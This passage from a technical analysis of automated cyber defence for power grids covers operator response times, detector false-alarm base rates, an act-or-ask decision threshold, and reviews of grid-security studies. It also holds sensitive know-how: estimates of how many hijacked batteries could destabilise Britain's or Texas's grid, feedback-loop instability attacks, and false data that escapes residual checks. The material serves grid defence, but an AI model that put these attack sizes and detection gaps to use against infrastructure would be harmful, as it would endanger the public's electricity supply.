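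In the simplest arrangement, two out of three relays have to agree. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the vote fails when two or three of them do, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 0.02 that is about 0.0012. The 0.0004 given by Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues is the chance that one particular pair fails, and three relays form three pairs. Both figures are much lower than the 0.02 for a single relay. The assumption of independence is weak against an attacker, though, because one successful method may work on all three relays if they have the same password or software flaw.

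HARMONIE extended voting to larger groups. The relays first work out a shared estimate of a quantity such as total load, using

*x*(next) = *W*[*qx* + (1 − *q*)*y*],

where *x* holds the relays' current estimates, *y* their new measurements, *q* the weight on the old estimates, and *W* the weight each relay gives to the others. They then vote on whether to act. The design calls for 2*f* + 1 relays to withstand *f* bad ones. That is enough for a simple majority if everyone receives the same votes, but a hacked relay might send different answers to different neighbours, and protocols that allow for this without signed messages normally need 3*f* + 1.

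In one simulation, a relay reported false values, and the others excluded it because its reports differed from their own by more than 10%. Excluding a relay can do the same harm as ignoring a suspect measurement, described above. The odd reading may be the true one, since a real fault often appears first at a single location. The developers acknowledge that load readings differ too much between places for comparison to reveal a bad relay. They also planned to test a denial-of-service attack during load shedding but ran out of time. Voting also adds messages and delay, and if too many relays stop responding, it can prevent a trip that the grid needs.

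### Later work from the same team

After HARMONIE, members of the team continued to develop detection and response. Sun and colleagues wanted their response engine to be a decision support system, and wrote that it was "not intended to be a fully automated machine". An operator would see its suggestions and could reject them, and the rejections would help to train it. In *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space* (2024), Sun, Haque and colleagues developed the idea further on emulated grids with nine and 24 buses. Their program chose ways to keep voltage within limits during a denial-of-service attack, which is a much smaller task than deciding whether to cut off a substation.

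The detection work is closer to practical use. Fragkos and colleagues trained a neural network only on normal data, treated anything it reproduced badly as abnormal, and reached 100% accuracy on their one emulated scenario. Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes tests of the team's later detector, griDNA, in emulation, then with real hardware, and then at a solar farm in New Mexico. Sandia rates griDNA at technology readiness level 8, one step below the top of the scale, and is looking for more pilot sites. griDNA alerts operators and security staff. Its field tests can show how often it raises false alarms on real traffic, but not what an automatic response to those alarms would do.

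### KTH's learned response and the price of a reset

In September 2026, Le and Stadler assigned explicit penalties to countermeasures in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*. At KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, they emulated an industrial network with two water tanks, each with its own controller, and three computers that supervised the controllers. An attacker started in the office network and tried to reach the tanks. A defending program could watch, reset one computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset restarted the component and changed its password and network address.

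The program acted every 30 seconds and tried to keep the total cost low:

| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 per step |
| Attacker has broken into a computer | 1.5 per step |
| Attacker has learned from a computer how to control the tanks | 3.5 per step |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 per step |
| Program resets a computer | 2 each time |
| Program resets a tank process | 3 each time |

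Resetting everything therefore carried a penalty of 12, slightly more than the penalty for leaving one tank corrupted for 30 seconds. These penalties determine how readily the program intervenes, so a utility using such a method would need to justify them as carefully as any relay setting.

The program's only information about the attacker was the number of packets passing between parts of the network, and these counts included normal traffic. The best version kept 500 estimates of how far the attacker had got and updated them as new counts arrived. It learned by trial and error in a simulation that used traffic patterns from 14 days of measurements in the emulated network. The training took about an hour.

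Le and Stadler tested the program against an attacker who took the quickest route, one who explored first, and one who avoided recently reset machines. In simulation, it beat a simple threshold rule against all three. It did somewhat worse in the more realistic emulated network, but its performance stayed close to that of an idealised program with complete information. This is good evidence that a program can choose useful resets from incomplete information on the network it was trained for. They didn't examine how well the method works on other networks. Every test included an attacker, so the results don't show how often the program would reset healthy equipment during months of normal operation.

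The cost function also leaves out most of what makes a grid countermeasure hard to reverse. In the model, a reset takes effect at once and returns the process to normal. If a reset instead stopped a turbine for six hours, and each 30 seconds of lost production added only 1 to the total cost, the reset would add 720, as much as leaving a tank process corrupted for 36 minutes. The program might then learn to wait or to choose a narrower step. The function also adds the costs of separate actions together. On a grid, disconnecting a second line can do far more harm than disconnecting the first, because neither line may then be available to carry the other's power.

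Even the network side of a reset carries a risk that its assigned value of 3 may not reflect. When a controller gets a new address, the supervisory computers need that address to communicate with it again. In the emulation, the software distributed the address automatically. If that step failed in a real plant, the operator would no longer be able to monitor a process that was running normally.

Le and Stadler state that their work does not yet consider operational safety, which would restrict what the defending program may do. They plan to add safety constraints and to test the method on an industrial testbed with a partner. For a grid, such constraints would have to rule out some resets, however small the penalty assigned to them. One example is resetting the only working controller of a generator that the area can't do without.

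## Comparing the time an attack leaves with the time an operator needs

Once a utility knows what each countermeasure could cost if applied by mistake, it can ask whether an operator would have time to prevent the mistake. Advice and approval modes can work only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(notify) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(execute) < time to harm.

The time to harm runs from the first detectable sign of the attack to the moment the countermeasure can no longer prevent the damage. The detector's delay uses up part of this time. HARMONIE, for example, examined 32 seconds of data at a time. Approval mode shortens only the last term.

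In veto mode, the utility has to choose a delay long enough for the operator to understand the announcement and object, but short enough for the countermeasure to take effect before the harm. If no delay meets both conditions, a countermeasure that takes effect in time will do so before the operator can object, so veto mode only adds an announcement to automatic mode.

### Why slow responses matter more than the average

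The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar test for the crews of nuclear power stations. It is part of the Commission's method for analysing human reliability, set out in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022). *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes the test as the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The available time ends when the undesired consequences occur.

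Both times vary, so comparing their averages can mislead. Suppose operators need 4 minutes in eight attacks out of ten and 20 minutes in the other two, for an average of 7.2 minutes. If the time to harm is 10 minutes, the average is short enough, but the operators are too late in one attack out of five. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single figure can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions.

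Long delays at different stages also tend to occur in the same incident. At night, fewer people are in the control room, and the operator may have to wake a security colleague before anyone can interpret the warning. This slows notification, understanding and decision together, so a utility that treats the delays as independent will underestimate how often the total is very long. Attackers can also choose when to strike, and the 2016 attack near Kyiv came just before midnight.

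Many simultaneous alarms slow people down too. For *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (2022), Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues observed the operators of Australia's electricity market with heart monitors and eye-tracking glasses. During unexpected events, the operators had to find the right procedure among hundreds of Word documents, look back and forth between seven screens and spend much more time telling colleagues what they were doing. The paper also cites earlier research in which people busy with a critical task failed to notice alarms. In a large grid, a second failure may occur while the operators are still deciding about the first, according to *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution* (2016).

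If the attack also cuts communications, the last term can grow from seconds to hours, because an operator who can't reach a substation over the network has to send a crew. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers also disabled one company's internal telephones.

### Five to ten minutes in a replica control room

Measured response times are scarce. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) timed one participant in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. In each of seven scenarios, a simulated grid lost a line or a transformer, and the participant had to find a remedy and carry it out. If the paper's unlabelled times are in seconds, the first attempts without AI assistance took between 4.8 and 10.1 minutes and averaged about 8. When the participant repeated three of the scenarios, the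 times fell to around three minutes.

The participant also tried the scenarios with a program that recommended remedies, and was slower in four of the seven. The longest attempt took just over the 15 minutes that the operations manual allowed for correcting the most serious low-voltage problems. The participant spent time checking the program's suggestions because it identified places by number, whereas operators know substations by name, and because it recommended load shedding too readily. The slowdown could be due to chance, since there was only one participant and the order of trials changed. But a utility shouldn't assume that a recommendation shortens the time an operator needs to understand a problem.

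An operator would probably need longer than these times in a real attack. They were measured from when the participant received the problem, so they leave out detection and most of the notification. The participant was also expecting a problem, had no other work to do and could trust the screens. But the participant had only a day of training on this grid, and an experienced operator may recognise a familiar fault at once. A utility can get better figures from its own unannounced drills, including some at night. Until it has them, five to ten minutes is a reasonable first guess for a decision about power equipment.

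### A fall to 48.8 Hz in 3.2 seconds

Some attacks leave far less time than that. With the lost share of generation written as the lost power *P* divided by the system rating *S*, the first section's formula for the initial change in frequency becomes

d*f*/d*t* = −(*P* × *f*₀) / (2 × *H* × *S*),

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency and *H* is also called the inertia constant. For a 30 GW, 50 Hz system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds that loses 1.8 GW,

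d*f*/d*t* = −(1.8 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30) = −0.375 Hz per second.

In Britain, relays start to disconnect customers automatically when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall from its normal 50 Hz to that level in 3.2 seconds, which is less time than an operator needs to read the alarm.

In practice, reserves slow the fall or stop it. British battery services can reach full power about a second after a disturbance. If 1 GW of batteries did so here, the frequency would already have dropped by 0.375 Hz, but the shortage would shrink to 0.8 GW and the rate of fall to about 0.17 Hz per second. The frequency would then reach 48.8 Hz about six seconds after the disturbance, unless other reserves covered the remaining 0.8 GW first. According to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, the British grid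 holds enough reserves to survive a sudden loss of 1.32 GW within its statutory frequency limits, and more in rarer events.

*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) simulates such falls in frequency on a model of the British transmission grid with about 40 GW of demand. In the simulations, an attacker suddenly switches on extra load near London. The table gives the smallest attack that took the frequency to 48.8 Hz and how long the fall lasted.

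| Batteries in the model | Smallest attack | Time to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,027 MW | 107 seconds |
| 500 MW, at full power once the frequency is 0.5 Hz off | 1,541 MW | 21 seconds |
| 500 MW, at full power once the frequency is 0.2 Hz off | 1,541 MW | 44 seconds |
| 500 MW, half of each kind | 1,541 MW | 27 seconds |

With the batteries, the attacker needed 50% more load. The falls were shorter because of these larger attacks, not because of the batteries themselves. The model without batteries is more fragile than the real grid, which should survive 1,320 MW, so the attack sizes matter less than the times. Even 107 seconds is much less than the participant in the replica control room needed. Accidents can be just as fast. Afzal and colleagues recount that in 2016 the whole of South Australia lost power 90 seconds after bad weather damaged a line.

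### How many hijacked batteries would it take?

Grid batteries serve as a reserve, but an attacker who controls them could use them against the grid by making them draw or supply power. A grid with less inertia is more sensitive to either, as *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) points out. In September 2026 the London company Centrii, which advises energy companies on the cost of cyber risk, published *Industry analysis shows 92% probability of a major attack*. It estimates that an attacker would need about 1,500 batteries in Texas, or 5.4% of the fleet, and about 400 in Britain, or 29%. It also describes a modelled blackout that unfolds in under two minutes.

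In the same research, Centrii extrapolated from an earlier academic result that 11 to 21 units of 2 MW each could destabilise a regional grid. Help Net Security noted that this estimate is about two orders of magnitude lower than the other and that Centrii does not reconcile them.

The British estimate is at least plausible in size. Britain has about 6.8 GW of batteries in roughly 1,400 units, so 400 average units amount to 1.9 GW. That is slightly more than the 1.8 GW that Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, calls the grid's "shock absorber". The Texan estimate is harder to explain. Units there average about 1 MW, so 1,500 of them supply only 1.5 GW, yet Narezzi says that Texas can absorb a larger loss than Britain. The Texan estimate would make more sense if the batteries switched from full discharge to full charge, which would double the change to 3 GW. But the same doubling would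 apply in Britain, and 200 units would then be enough there.

The small number has a much weaker basis. It goes back to *From Balance to Breach* (Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a city with 210 MW of demand and a single 2 MW battery. The researchers first used random changes in demand to push the frequency out of its normal range. Then they altered demand by 0.3 MW, or 15% of the battery's power, in step with the battery's corrections, and the frequency swung rapidly back and forth.

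The simulator calculated frequency as production divided by consumption, times 50 Hz. That formula leaves out inertia, so the frequency jumps the moment demand changes, and the model has no large neighbouring grid to share the disturbance. It also treated any deviation of more than 0.1 Hz as abnormal, while the British operator accepts 0.2 Hz in normal operation. The simulation shows that an attacker can turn a battery's control loop against itself, but it doesn't support an estimate of 11 to 21 units for a real regional grid.

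Centrii's estimated probability of at least one major attack by 2031 is 92%, though no such attack has happened yet. The estimate comes from 10,000 simulated runs with assumed rates of compromise and an assumed yearly gain in attackers' skill, so it mostly reflects those assumptions.

A detector would also have trouble recognising a battery attack in time. Grid companies pay battery owners to switch from charging to discharging in under a second, so a sudden swing is not enough to show an attack. Normal battery operation already affects the grid frequency. *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (Hartmann, De Din and colleagues, 2025) traced a one-minute pattern in the frequency to battery control systems and found that it had grown substantially in Britain and the Nordic countries.

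Narezzi suggests looking instead for batteries at several sites that reinforce a disturbance rather than damp it. A detector has to monitor the disturbance for a while to identify them. The oscillation before the Spanish blackout of April 2025 had a frequency of 0.63 Hz, so five cycles would take about eight seconds. An expert panel took eleven months to conclude that a cyberattack had not caused the blackout.

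### The same attack, weeks earlier

Operators have more time to respond if they detect the intrusion that precedes an attack. Centrii estimates that an attacker would need two to five weeks to get into a cloud platform that controls batteries. If an unfamiliar login is detected in the first week, someone has days to phone the account's owner, reset the password and check what else the intruder has accessed. The large Polish plant had even longer, since an intruder explored its network months before the attack. In such cases, advice mode leaves the operator ample time to act, even with a night's delay.

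A single attack therefore needs several time tests, one for each sign that a detector could notice and each countermeasure still available at that point. The utility should also ask who would see the early signs. A few companies trade and dispatch batteries for many owners, and they and the manufacturers hold the command records. The grid operator may see nothing until the batteries' output changes. Unless those companies have to report suspicious logins, the operator may not learn of the attack during the weeks when their logs already show signs of it.

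### Machine-learned load shedding against instability attacks

Researchers have tried to teach software which customers to disconnect in the last few seconds of an attack. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that links two parts of a grid that normally interact little. The attacker reads a value in one part and uses it to change a value in the other, which creates a feedback loop that makes small swings grow until equipment disconnects.

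Ordinary load-shedding plans, which specify the loads in advance, may not help. On a simulated 14-bus grid, Tackett and colleagues found that disconnecting the same load stopped one attack but made another worse.

Their method starts with an alarm that continually fits a set of waves to the latest measurements and goes off if one of the waves is growing. Some utilities already use this conventional mathematics to find dangerous oscillations. A neural network then takes one candidate load and ten seconds of measurements from the whole grid, and predicts whether disconnecting that load would make the grid stable. It repeats this for each load and lists which are worth disconnecting and which are not. An operator or another program then chooses which loads to disconnect.

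Tackett and colleagues simulated 12,808 combinations of attack and disconnected load, and set some aside for testing. Of the 2,561 test cases, 599 ended in a stable grid. They had set the network to be cautious, since a wrong "stable" could make the attack worse:

| Result on the test cases | Value |
|---|---|
| Cases labelled correctly | 92% |
| "Stable" labels that were right (precision) | 95% |
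| Stable cases that the network found (recall) | 68% |
| F1 score for stable cases, which combines the two | 0.79 |

The paper's main result is an overall F1 score of 0.92, but that figure is the share of correct labels. A program that always answered "unstable" would have scored 0.77, because most disconnections didn't help. The precision is more informative. Disconnecting a load that the network recommended stabilised the grid in 95% of cases, compared with 23% for a load picked at random. For many attacks, disconnecting any single load would have failed.

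In every simulation, the load switched off ten seconds after the attack began. Preliminary runs indicated that the exact moment made no difference while the swings were still small, but Tackett and colleagues don't report how long the swings stay small, so it is unclear whether an operator would have time to choose from the list. If the swings became dangerous within a minute, approval mode would fail the test.

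A real grid would add delays that the simulation leaves out. The trained network needs detailed measurements from everywhere at once, and SCADA typically collects them too slowly. Relays measure fast enough, but only locally, and many local programs shedding load separately could destabilise the grid. Tackett and colleagues trained the network to disconnect only one load. They didn't test it with a falsified sensor, although an attacker who can alter values to create the feedback loop may well be able to alter others. They also left out about half of the possible combinations because of problems with the simulator. All of them have ties to the company whose software they used. Their result is a promising proof of concept for a kind of attack that is not yet common.

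### When no operator can respond in time

When an attack takes seconds and an operator needs minutes to respond, a utility that rejects automatic AI action is relying on the grid's existing relays and pre-planned schemes, not on the operator. The utility should therefore compare the AI system with those relays and schemes.

Fixed protection is hard to improve on when power is suddenly lost, because a low-frequency relay works the same way whatever the cause. In the simulations by Maksud and Lakshminarayana, automatically disconnecting 5% of the load brought the frequency back to between 49.4 and 49.9 Hz. An AI system that needs ten seconds of data would often respond after the relays had acted. To justify its risk, it would have to prevent the disconnection altogether or spare customers that the relays would cut off.

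The case for AI is stronger where a fixed plan can make things worse, as with the growing swings that Tackett and colleagues simulated. Even there, the software need not do everything in the last ten seconds. It could work out in advance which loads to disconnect under various conditions, and engineers could check the list before any attack. A conventional alarm would then trigger the approved step. This only works for attacks that someone has anticipated, but it lets engineers make the decision without time pressure.

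Early network measures can give the operator more time during an attack. Suppose an intruder at a contractor's workstation could send a harmful command within 5 minutes, and the operator needs 10 minutes to decide whether to disconnect the equipment. If the system automatically blocks the workstation's commands after 30 seconds, the intruder has to find another route, and the operator can investigate before disconnecting anything. Nobody knows how long that will take the intruder, so the utility should not count on a fixed number of extra minutes.

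For batteries, the equivalent is to cut the link to a suspect cloud platform. Öhrström and colleagues propose a kill switch that puts the battery system into a fail-safe mode that keeps it working without the cloud. If the batteries stopped instead, a false alarm would remove the reserves that protect the grid from the next fault. Before a utility lets software cut the link, it therefore has to know what each battery does when the connection is lost.

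Once an attacker has installed a program with a timer, as in Kyiv in 2016, blocking the attacker's connection gives the operator no extra time, because the program no longer needs the connection.

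## Deciding how sure the detector must be before it acts

When an operator can't respond in time, the utility still has to decide whether an alarm is reliable enough for the system to act alone. Alarms from a detector with an excellent test score may not be reliable enough, because attacks are rare and the detector makes a very large number of decisions.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector that examines 32 seconds of data at a time, as HARMONIE did, makes 985,500 decisions a year if the windows don't overlap. Suppose it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the windows without an attack. That gives about 986 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If one window a year contains an attack and the detector has a 95% chance of recognising it, the chance that an alarm is right is

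0.95 / (0.95 + 985.5) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

The share of windows that contain an attack is called the base rate. Its effect is easiest to see in odds:

odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before the alarm × *D*/*F*,

where *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Here *D*/*F* is 950, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 950, but they start at about 1 to 985,500. Raising the detection rate to 100% would change almost nothing. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would make an alarm right about 1% of the time.

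The base rate of attacks also changes. Suppose staff find an intruder's account on the office network and expect an attack on the OT network within a week. A week has 18,900 windows, so the same alarm would then be right about 5% of the time. A utility could let its system act on weaker evidence during such a week, provided someone decides when the week starts and ends.

Assuming one attack window a year is a simplification. Most attacks last longer than 32 seconds, so the detector has several chances to catch them, while one maintenance job may set off dozens of false alarms. A utility that measures its own rates should therefore count whole incidents for both attacks and false alarms.

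### Requiring two detectors to agree

The system could act only when two detectors agree. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in the same window about once a year (0.1% × 0.1% of the windows). Both recognise an attack with probability 0.95², or about 90%. The chance that a joint alarm is right is then

0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.9855) ≈ 48%.

The price is that the pair misses about 10% of attacks, twice as many as one detector alone.

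But detectors that monitor the same network often make the same mistakes. Both may flag a software update as an attack if it is new to them. The table shows what happens to the joint alarm if the second detector repeats some of the first one's false alarms.

| False alarms that the second detector repeats | Joint false alarms a year | Chance that a joint alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 48% |
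| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 10% | 99 | 0.9% |
| All | 986 | 0.1% |

Even if the detectors share only one false alarm in ten, most of the benefit is lost. The utility can measure this overlap by running both detectors on normal traffic. It could reduce the overlap by ignoring alarms during planned work, but it could then miss an attack like the one at the smaller Polish plant, where the attackers stopped the turbine during maintenance.

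Detectors can also miss the same attacks, such as false data that leave the state estimator's mismatch, or residual, looking normal. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) simulated such attacks on six test grids with 14 to 200 buses. They tested the standard statistical check and a neural network trained on normal measurements, and neither raised alarms more often than the false-alarm rate set for genuine data. In the formula above, *D* is then no larger than *F*, so an alarm from either detector is no evidence of such an attack, and requiring both to agree doesn't help.

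The neural network let through even more of the false data than the statistical check. Xiao and Weng trace the problem to what these checks measure, so a better detector of the same kind would not solve it. A second detector should therefore use other data, such as network traffic or the record of commands. In the simulations, the false data replaced readings across the whole grid, which is harder in practice than altering those from one substation.

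### A rule for acting or asking

Whether 48% is enough depends on the harm at stake and on what asking the operator would achieve. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the alarm is right.
- *A* is the harm the attack does if it succeeds.
- *W* is the harm of a wrongful action.
- *q* is the chance that asking fails to stop a real attack, because the operator answers too late or refuses.
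- *e* is the chance that the operator approves a wrongful action.

Assume for now that immediate action always stops the attack and that asking has no other cost. The expected harm is then:

| Choice | If there is an attack | If there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | *W* |
| Ask the operator | *qA* | *eW* |

Acting at once does less harm on average when (1 − *p*)*W* is smaller than *pqA* + (1 − *p*)*eW*, which simplifies to

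*pqA* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*W*.

The left side is the attack damage that asking would fail to prevent. The right side is the wrongful harm that the operator would prevent. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* = (1 − *e*)*W* / [*qA* + (1 − *e*)*W*].

Suppose a successful attack costs $10 million, a wrongful action costs $0.5 million, and the operator approves one wrongful action in ten. If the attack is fast and asking the operator fails to stop it 30% of the time, the detector should act without asking when the probability of an attack is above 0.45 / (3 + 0.45), or about 13%. If the attack is slow and asking fails only 2% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.45 / (0.2 + 0.45), or about 69%.

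The 48% alarm lies between the two thresholds. In the fast attack, the expected cost is about $0.26 million for acting and about $1.46 million for asking, so the system should act. In the slow attack, acting still costs $0.26 million but asking costs only $0.12 million, so it should ask. The better choice switches from asking to acting when *q* rises above about 5%. A utility can estimate part of *q* from the time comparison in the previous section. For example, if operators are too late in one attack out of five, *q* is at least 20%.

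An alarm from a single detector is right 0.1% of the time, too rarely to justify this countermeasure in either case. The threshold would be about 4% even if asking the operator never stopped an attack. With *q* at 0.3, that alarm would justify only countermeasures that cost less than about $3,200 when applied by mistake. Blocking a contractor's workstation may cost less than that, but the system would block someone nearly three times a day.

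Engineers can count false alarms more easily than they can estimate *p*, so it helps to rewrite the rule. With one attack a year, acting makes sense if the number of false alarms a year is below

*DqA* / [(1 − *e*)*W*].

A single detector that catches 95% of attacks can raise at most about six false alarms a year in the case of the fast attack, and one every two to three years in the case of the slow one.

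### When the assumptions don't hold

Immediate action may fail too. If it fails with probability *r*, the rule becomes

*p*(*q* − *r*)*A* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*W*.

When *r* is 0.1, the threshold for the fast attack rises from 13% to 18%. If acting automatically is as likely to fail as asking the operator first, for example because a program with a timer is already in place, there is no reason to act without the operator.

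Some countermeasures do harm even when the attack is real. For example, customers whom the system disconnects lose power whether or not there is an attack. Successful action then replaces the attack's harm, *A*, with its own, *W*, so *A* in the original rule becomes *A* − *W*. This makes little difference when *W* is $0.5 million, but it raises the threshold for the fast attack from 60% to 75% when *W* is $5 million.

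Asking also takes up the operator's time. If each question adds a loss of *k*, the system should act when *pqA* + *k* exceeds (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*W*. Answering 986 false alarms a year at ten minutes each would take 164 hours, and an operator who gets that many may become slower or approve requests without checking them. For a very mild countermeasure, such as making someone log in again, asking may do more harm than the mistake it could prevent, in which case the system should act however small *p* is.

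The dollar figures are guesses, but only the ratio of *W* to *A* affects the threshold. If the attack could cost anything from $5 million to $20 million, the threshold is between 7% and 23% for the fast attack and between 53% and 82% for the slow one. The decision about the 48% alarm stays the same across either range. If a utility's decision does change within the plausible range of costs, it should ask the operator or choose a milder countermeasure.

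An average can also hide unacceptable harm. If a wrongful action could cut off a hospital, the utility may forbid it whatever the value of *p*. If an attacker provokes alarms on purpose, past false-alarm rates don't predict future ones.

### What happens to a good test result when attacks are rare

Researchers often report precision, the share of alarms that are right. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data, so almost any detector looks reliable in a test with many attacks.

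In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) restrict what an automated defence may do next. Their program learns from past data which events cause which others and uses this to build a map of permitted steps. For example, it can't go from an alert to stopping the threat without collecting the evidence the map requires. Two learned policies then propose an action. One is rewarded mainly for stopping threats and the other for preventing unjustified disruption. The program refers the decision to a person if the policies disagree too much or if the explanation's quality score is too low.

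On laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices, the program wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. Without the causal model, the rate was 59.4%, much worse than the existing detectors, so the causal model partly makes up for a weakness in the rest of the program. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two policies may share blind spots. Both use the same network design and inputs and differ only in their rewards, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent detectors.

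The program's precision was 99.7%. Together with its other results, that figure implies that about 86% of the test cases were attacks.

Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, let software take the much more drastic step of islanding a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. They simulated four connected microgrids with 118 buses each. A learned controller could do this when it suspected false measurements, and then had to keep its microgrid separate for at least four time steps. Whenever a microgrid was not under attack, a new attack had a 45% chance of starting at the next step.

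The controllers islanded microgrids 4,649 times, and 77.8% of these islandings coincided with a real attack. Peivand and Nosratabadi take this as evidence that the islanding responds intelligently to attacks. But the detectors' average precision of 93.7%, detection rate of 55% and false-alarm rate of 14.2% imply that attacks were under way about 79% of the time, so islanding at random moments would have coincided with an attack about as often.

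When the microgrids shared what their controllers had learned, separations rose by 65% compared with a simpler version without sharing. The detection rate rose by less than one percentage point, while the false-alarm rate rose from 8.8% to 14.2%. About 1,030 of the 4,649 separations happened without an attack. These did little harm in this model, probably because each microgrid had enough generation of its own. All the separations together disconnected only about 3 MWh of demand. Separating an area that imports much of its power would do far more harm.

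The study also shows that detection rates depend on whether time steps or whole attacks are counted. When attackers falsified only a few measurements, the detectors detected 4% to 11% of the affected time steps but at least 95% of the attacks. False alarms are also more likely over a whole period than at a single step. If errors at different steps are independent, a false alarm rate of 14.2% per step gives a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps without an attack.

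The next table applies the published rates to a detector that makes one decision every 32 seconds and faces one attack window a year.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | False alarms a year | Precision with one attack window a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector in the example | 95% | 0.1% | – | 986 | 0.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 96% | 1.8% | 99.7% | 17,700 | 0.005% |
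| Peivand and Nosratabadi | 55% | 14.2% | 93.7% | 140,000 | 0.0004% |

At a precision of 0.005% and the fast-attack costs above, the rule would allow automatic action only if a mistake cost less than about $180. The rates on a real grid could be better or worse, because one study used laboratory traffic and the other used a simulation.

### Choosing thresholds and penalties

*Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) sets explicit thresholds for action. On a simulated 30-bus grid, its program estimates the probability that an attacker controls each of 55 measurement streams, and it must isolate a stream when that probability reaches 0.90. For commands to generators, the threshold is 0.20 for imposing restrictions, 0.15 for lifting them and 0.95 for emergency measures. The gap between 0.20 and 0.15 keeps the program from repeatedly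 imposing and lifting restrictions.

How hard it is to reach a threshold of 0.90 depends on the starting belief. In the simulation, a compromised stream has a 90% chance of setting off an alert and a healthy one has a 5% chance, so each alert multiplies the odds that the stream is compromised by 18. Five of the 55 streams are compromised at the start, so the initial odds are 1 to 10. Ignoring the attacker's movements between alerts, one alert raises the probability for a stream to 64% and a second raises it to 97%, which is enough to isolate it. If the starting belief were one attack window in 985,500, reaching the threshold would take six alerts in a row, each providing independent evidence.

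Under the act-or-ask rule, a threshold of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so it assumes that (1 − *e*)*W* equals 9*qA*. With *e* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.3, wrongly isolating the stream would have to do three times as much harm as the attack to justify that threshold. With *q* at 0.02, it would have to do only a fifth as much. Lotto and colleagues chose their thresholds to illustrate the method, and a utility should not copy them.

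The program can also take milder steps. It can give a suspect stream less weight in the state estimator, or show it to the operator but keep it out of automatic calculations. With these options, the share of false-data attacks that passed the checks and noticeably distorted the estimate fell from 70% to 6%, compared with 5% for a version that could only isolate streams. The milder version kept slightly more data visible, 98.6% compared with 98.1%. The system can take a milder step at a lower *p* when that step works almost as well as isolation and a mistake does less harm.

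Restricting generator commands sometimes did harm by itself. At normal demand, 15 of 8,000 decisions broke a hard limit, such as the balance between supply and demand. With 10% more demand, 23 did. The same requests broke no limit when the program let all commands through. A threshold that suits a mild day may therefore be too low in a heatwave. The program tried to predict this harm before choosing, but the prediction never changed its choice in 24,000 decisions at three levels of demand. A utility should check that such a prediction works before relying on it.

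*A* and *W* are even harder to estimate when the harm comes from a poor operating plan. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026) assigned separate penalties to missed attacks and false alarms, and used them to plan how much each generator should produce. They took each generator's share of the total penalties, multiplied it by a scaling factor, and added the result to the generator's operating cost, so the plan favoured generators with fewer or less heavily penalised errors. They retrained a simple detector 100 times and kept the result with the lowest total cost.

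The largest improvement was about 0.2% on one benchmark dataset and 0.07% on another. These small gains are hard to interpret. The method kept the original plan if it found nothing better, so it could not show a loss. The total cost included the penalties, so a lower total doesn't necessarily mean the utility would spend less. Because of the division, halving the detector's errors at every generator would leave the charges unchanged.

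Sohag and colleagues also tuned the penalties to give the lowest cost. A utility instead has to estimate the harm of each error first, then accept whatever threshold follows from those estimates. The study is right to treat the two errors differently, but it gives no values for *A* or *W* that a utility could use.

### Checking a score against real outcomes

To apply a threshold, the utility needs a calibrated detector, one whose scores match how often attacks occur. Calibration on one set of data doesn't carry over to another with a different base rate. The correction is

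real odds = odds from the score × (real base-rate odds / base-rate odds in the calibration data).

The contractor's workstation scored 0.93 at 3:10 a.m. If engineers had calibrated the detector on data in which half the cases were attacks, the odds from the score would be 0.93/0.07, or about 13 to 1, and the base-rate odds in the data would be 1 to 1. With one attack window a year, the corrected probability of an attack would be about 0.0013%. The missing work order makes an attack more likely, but to estimate how much more likely, the utility would need to know how often contractors do urgent work without one.

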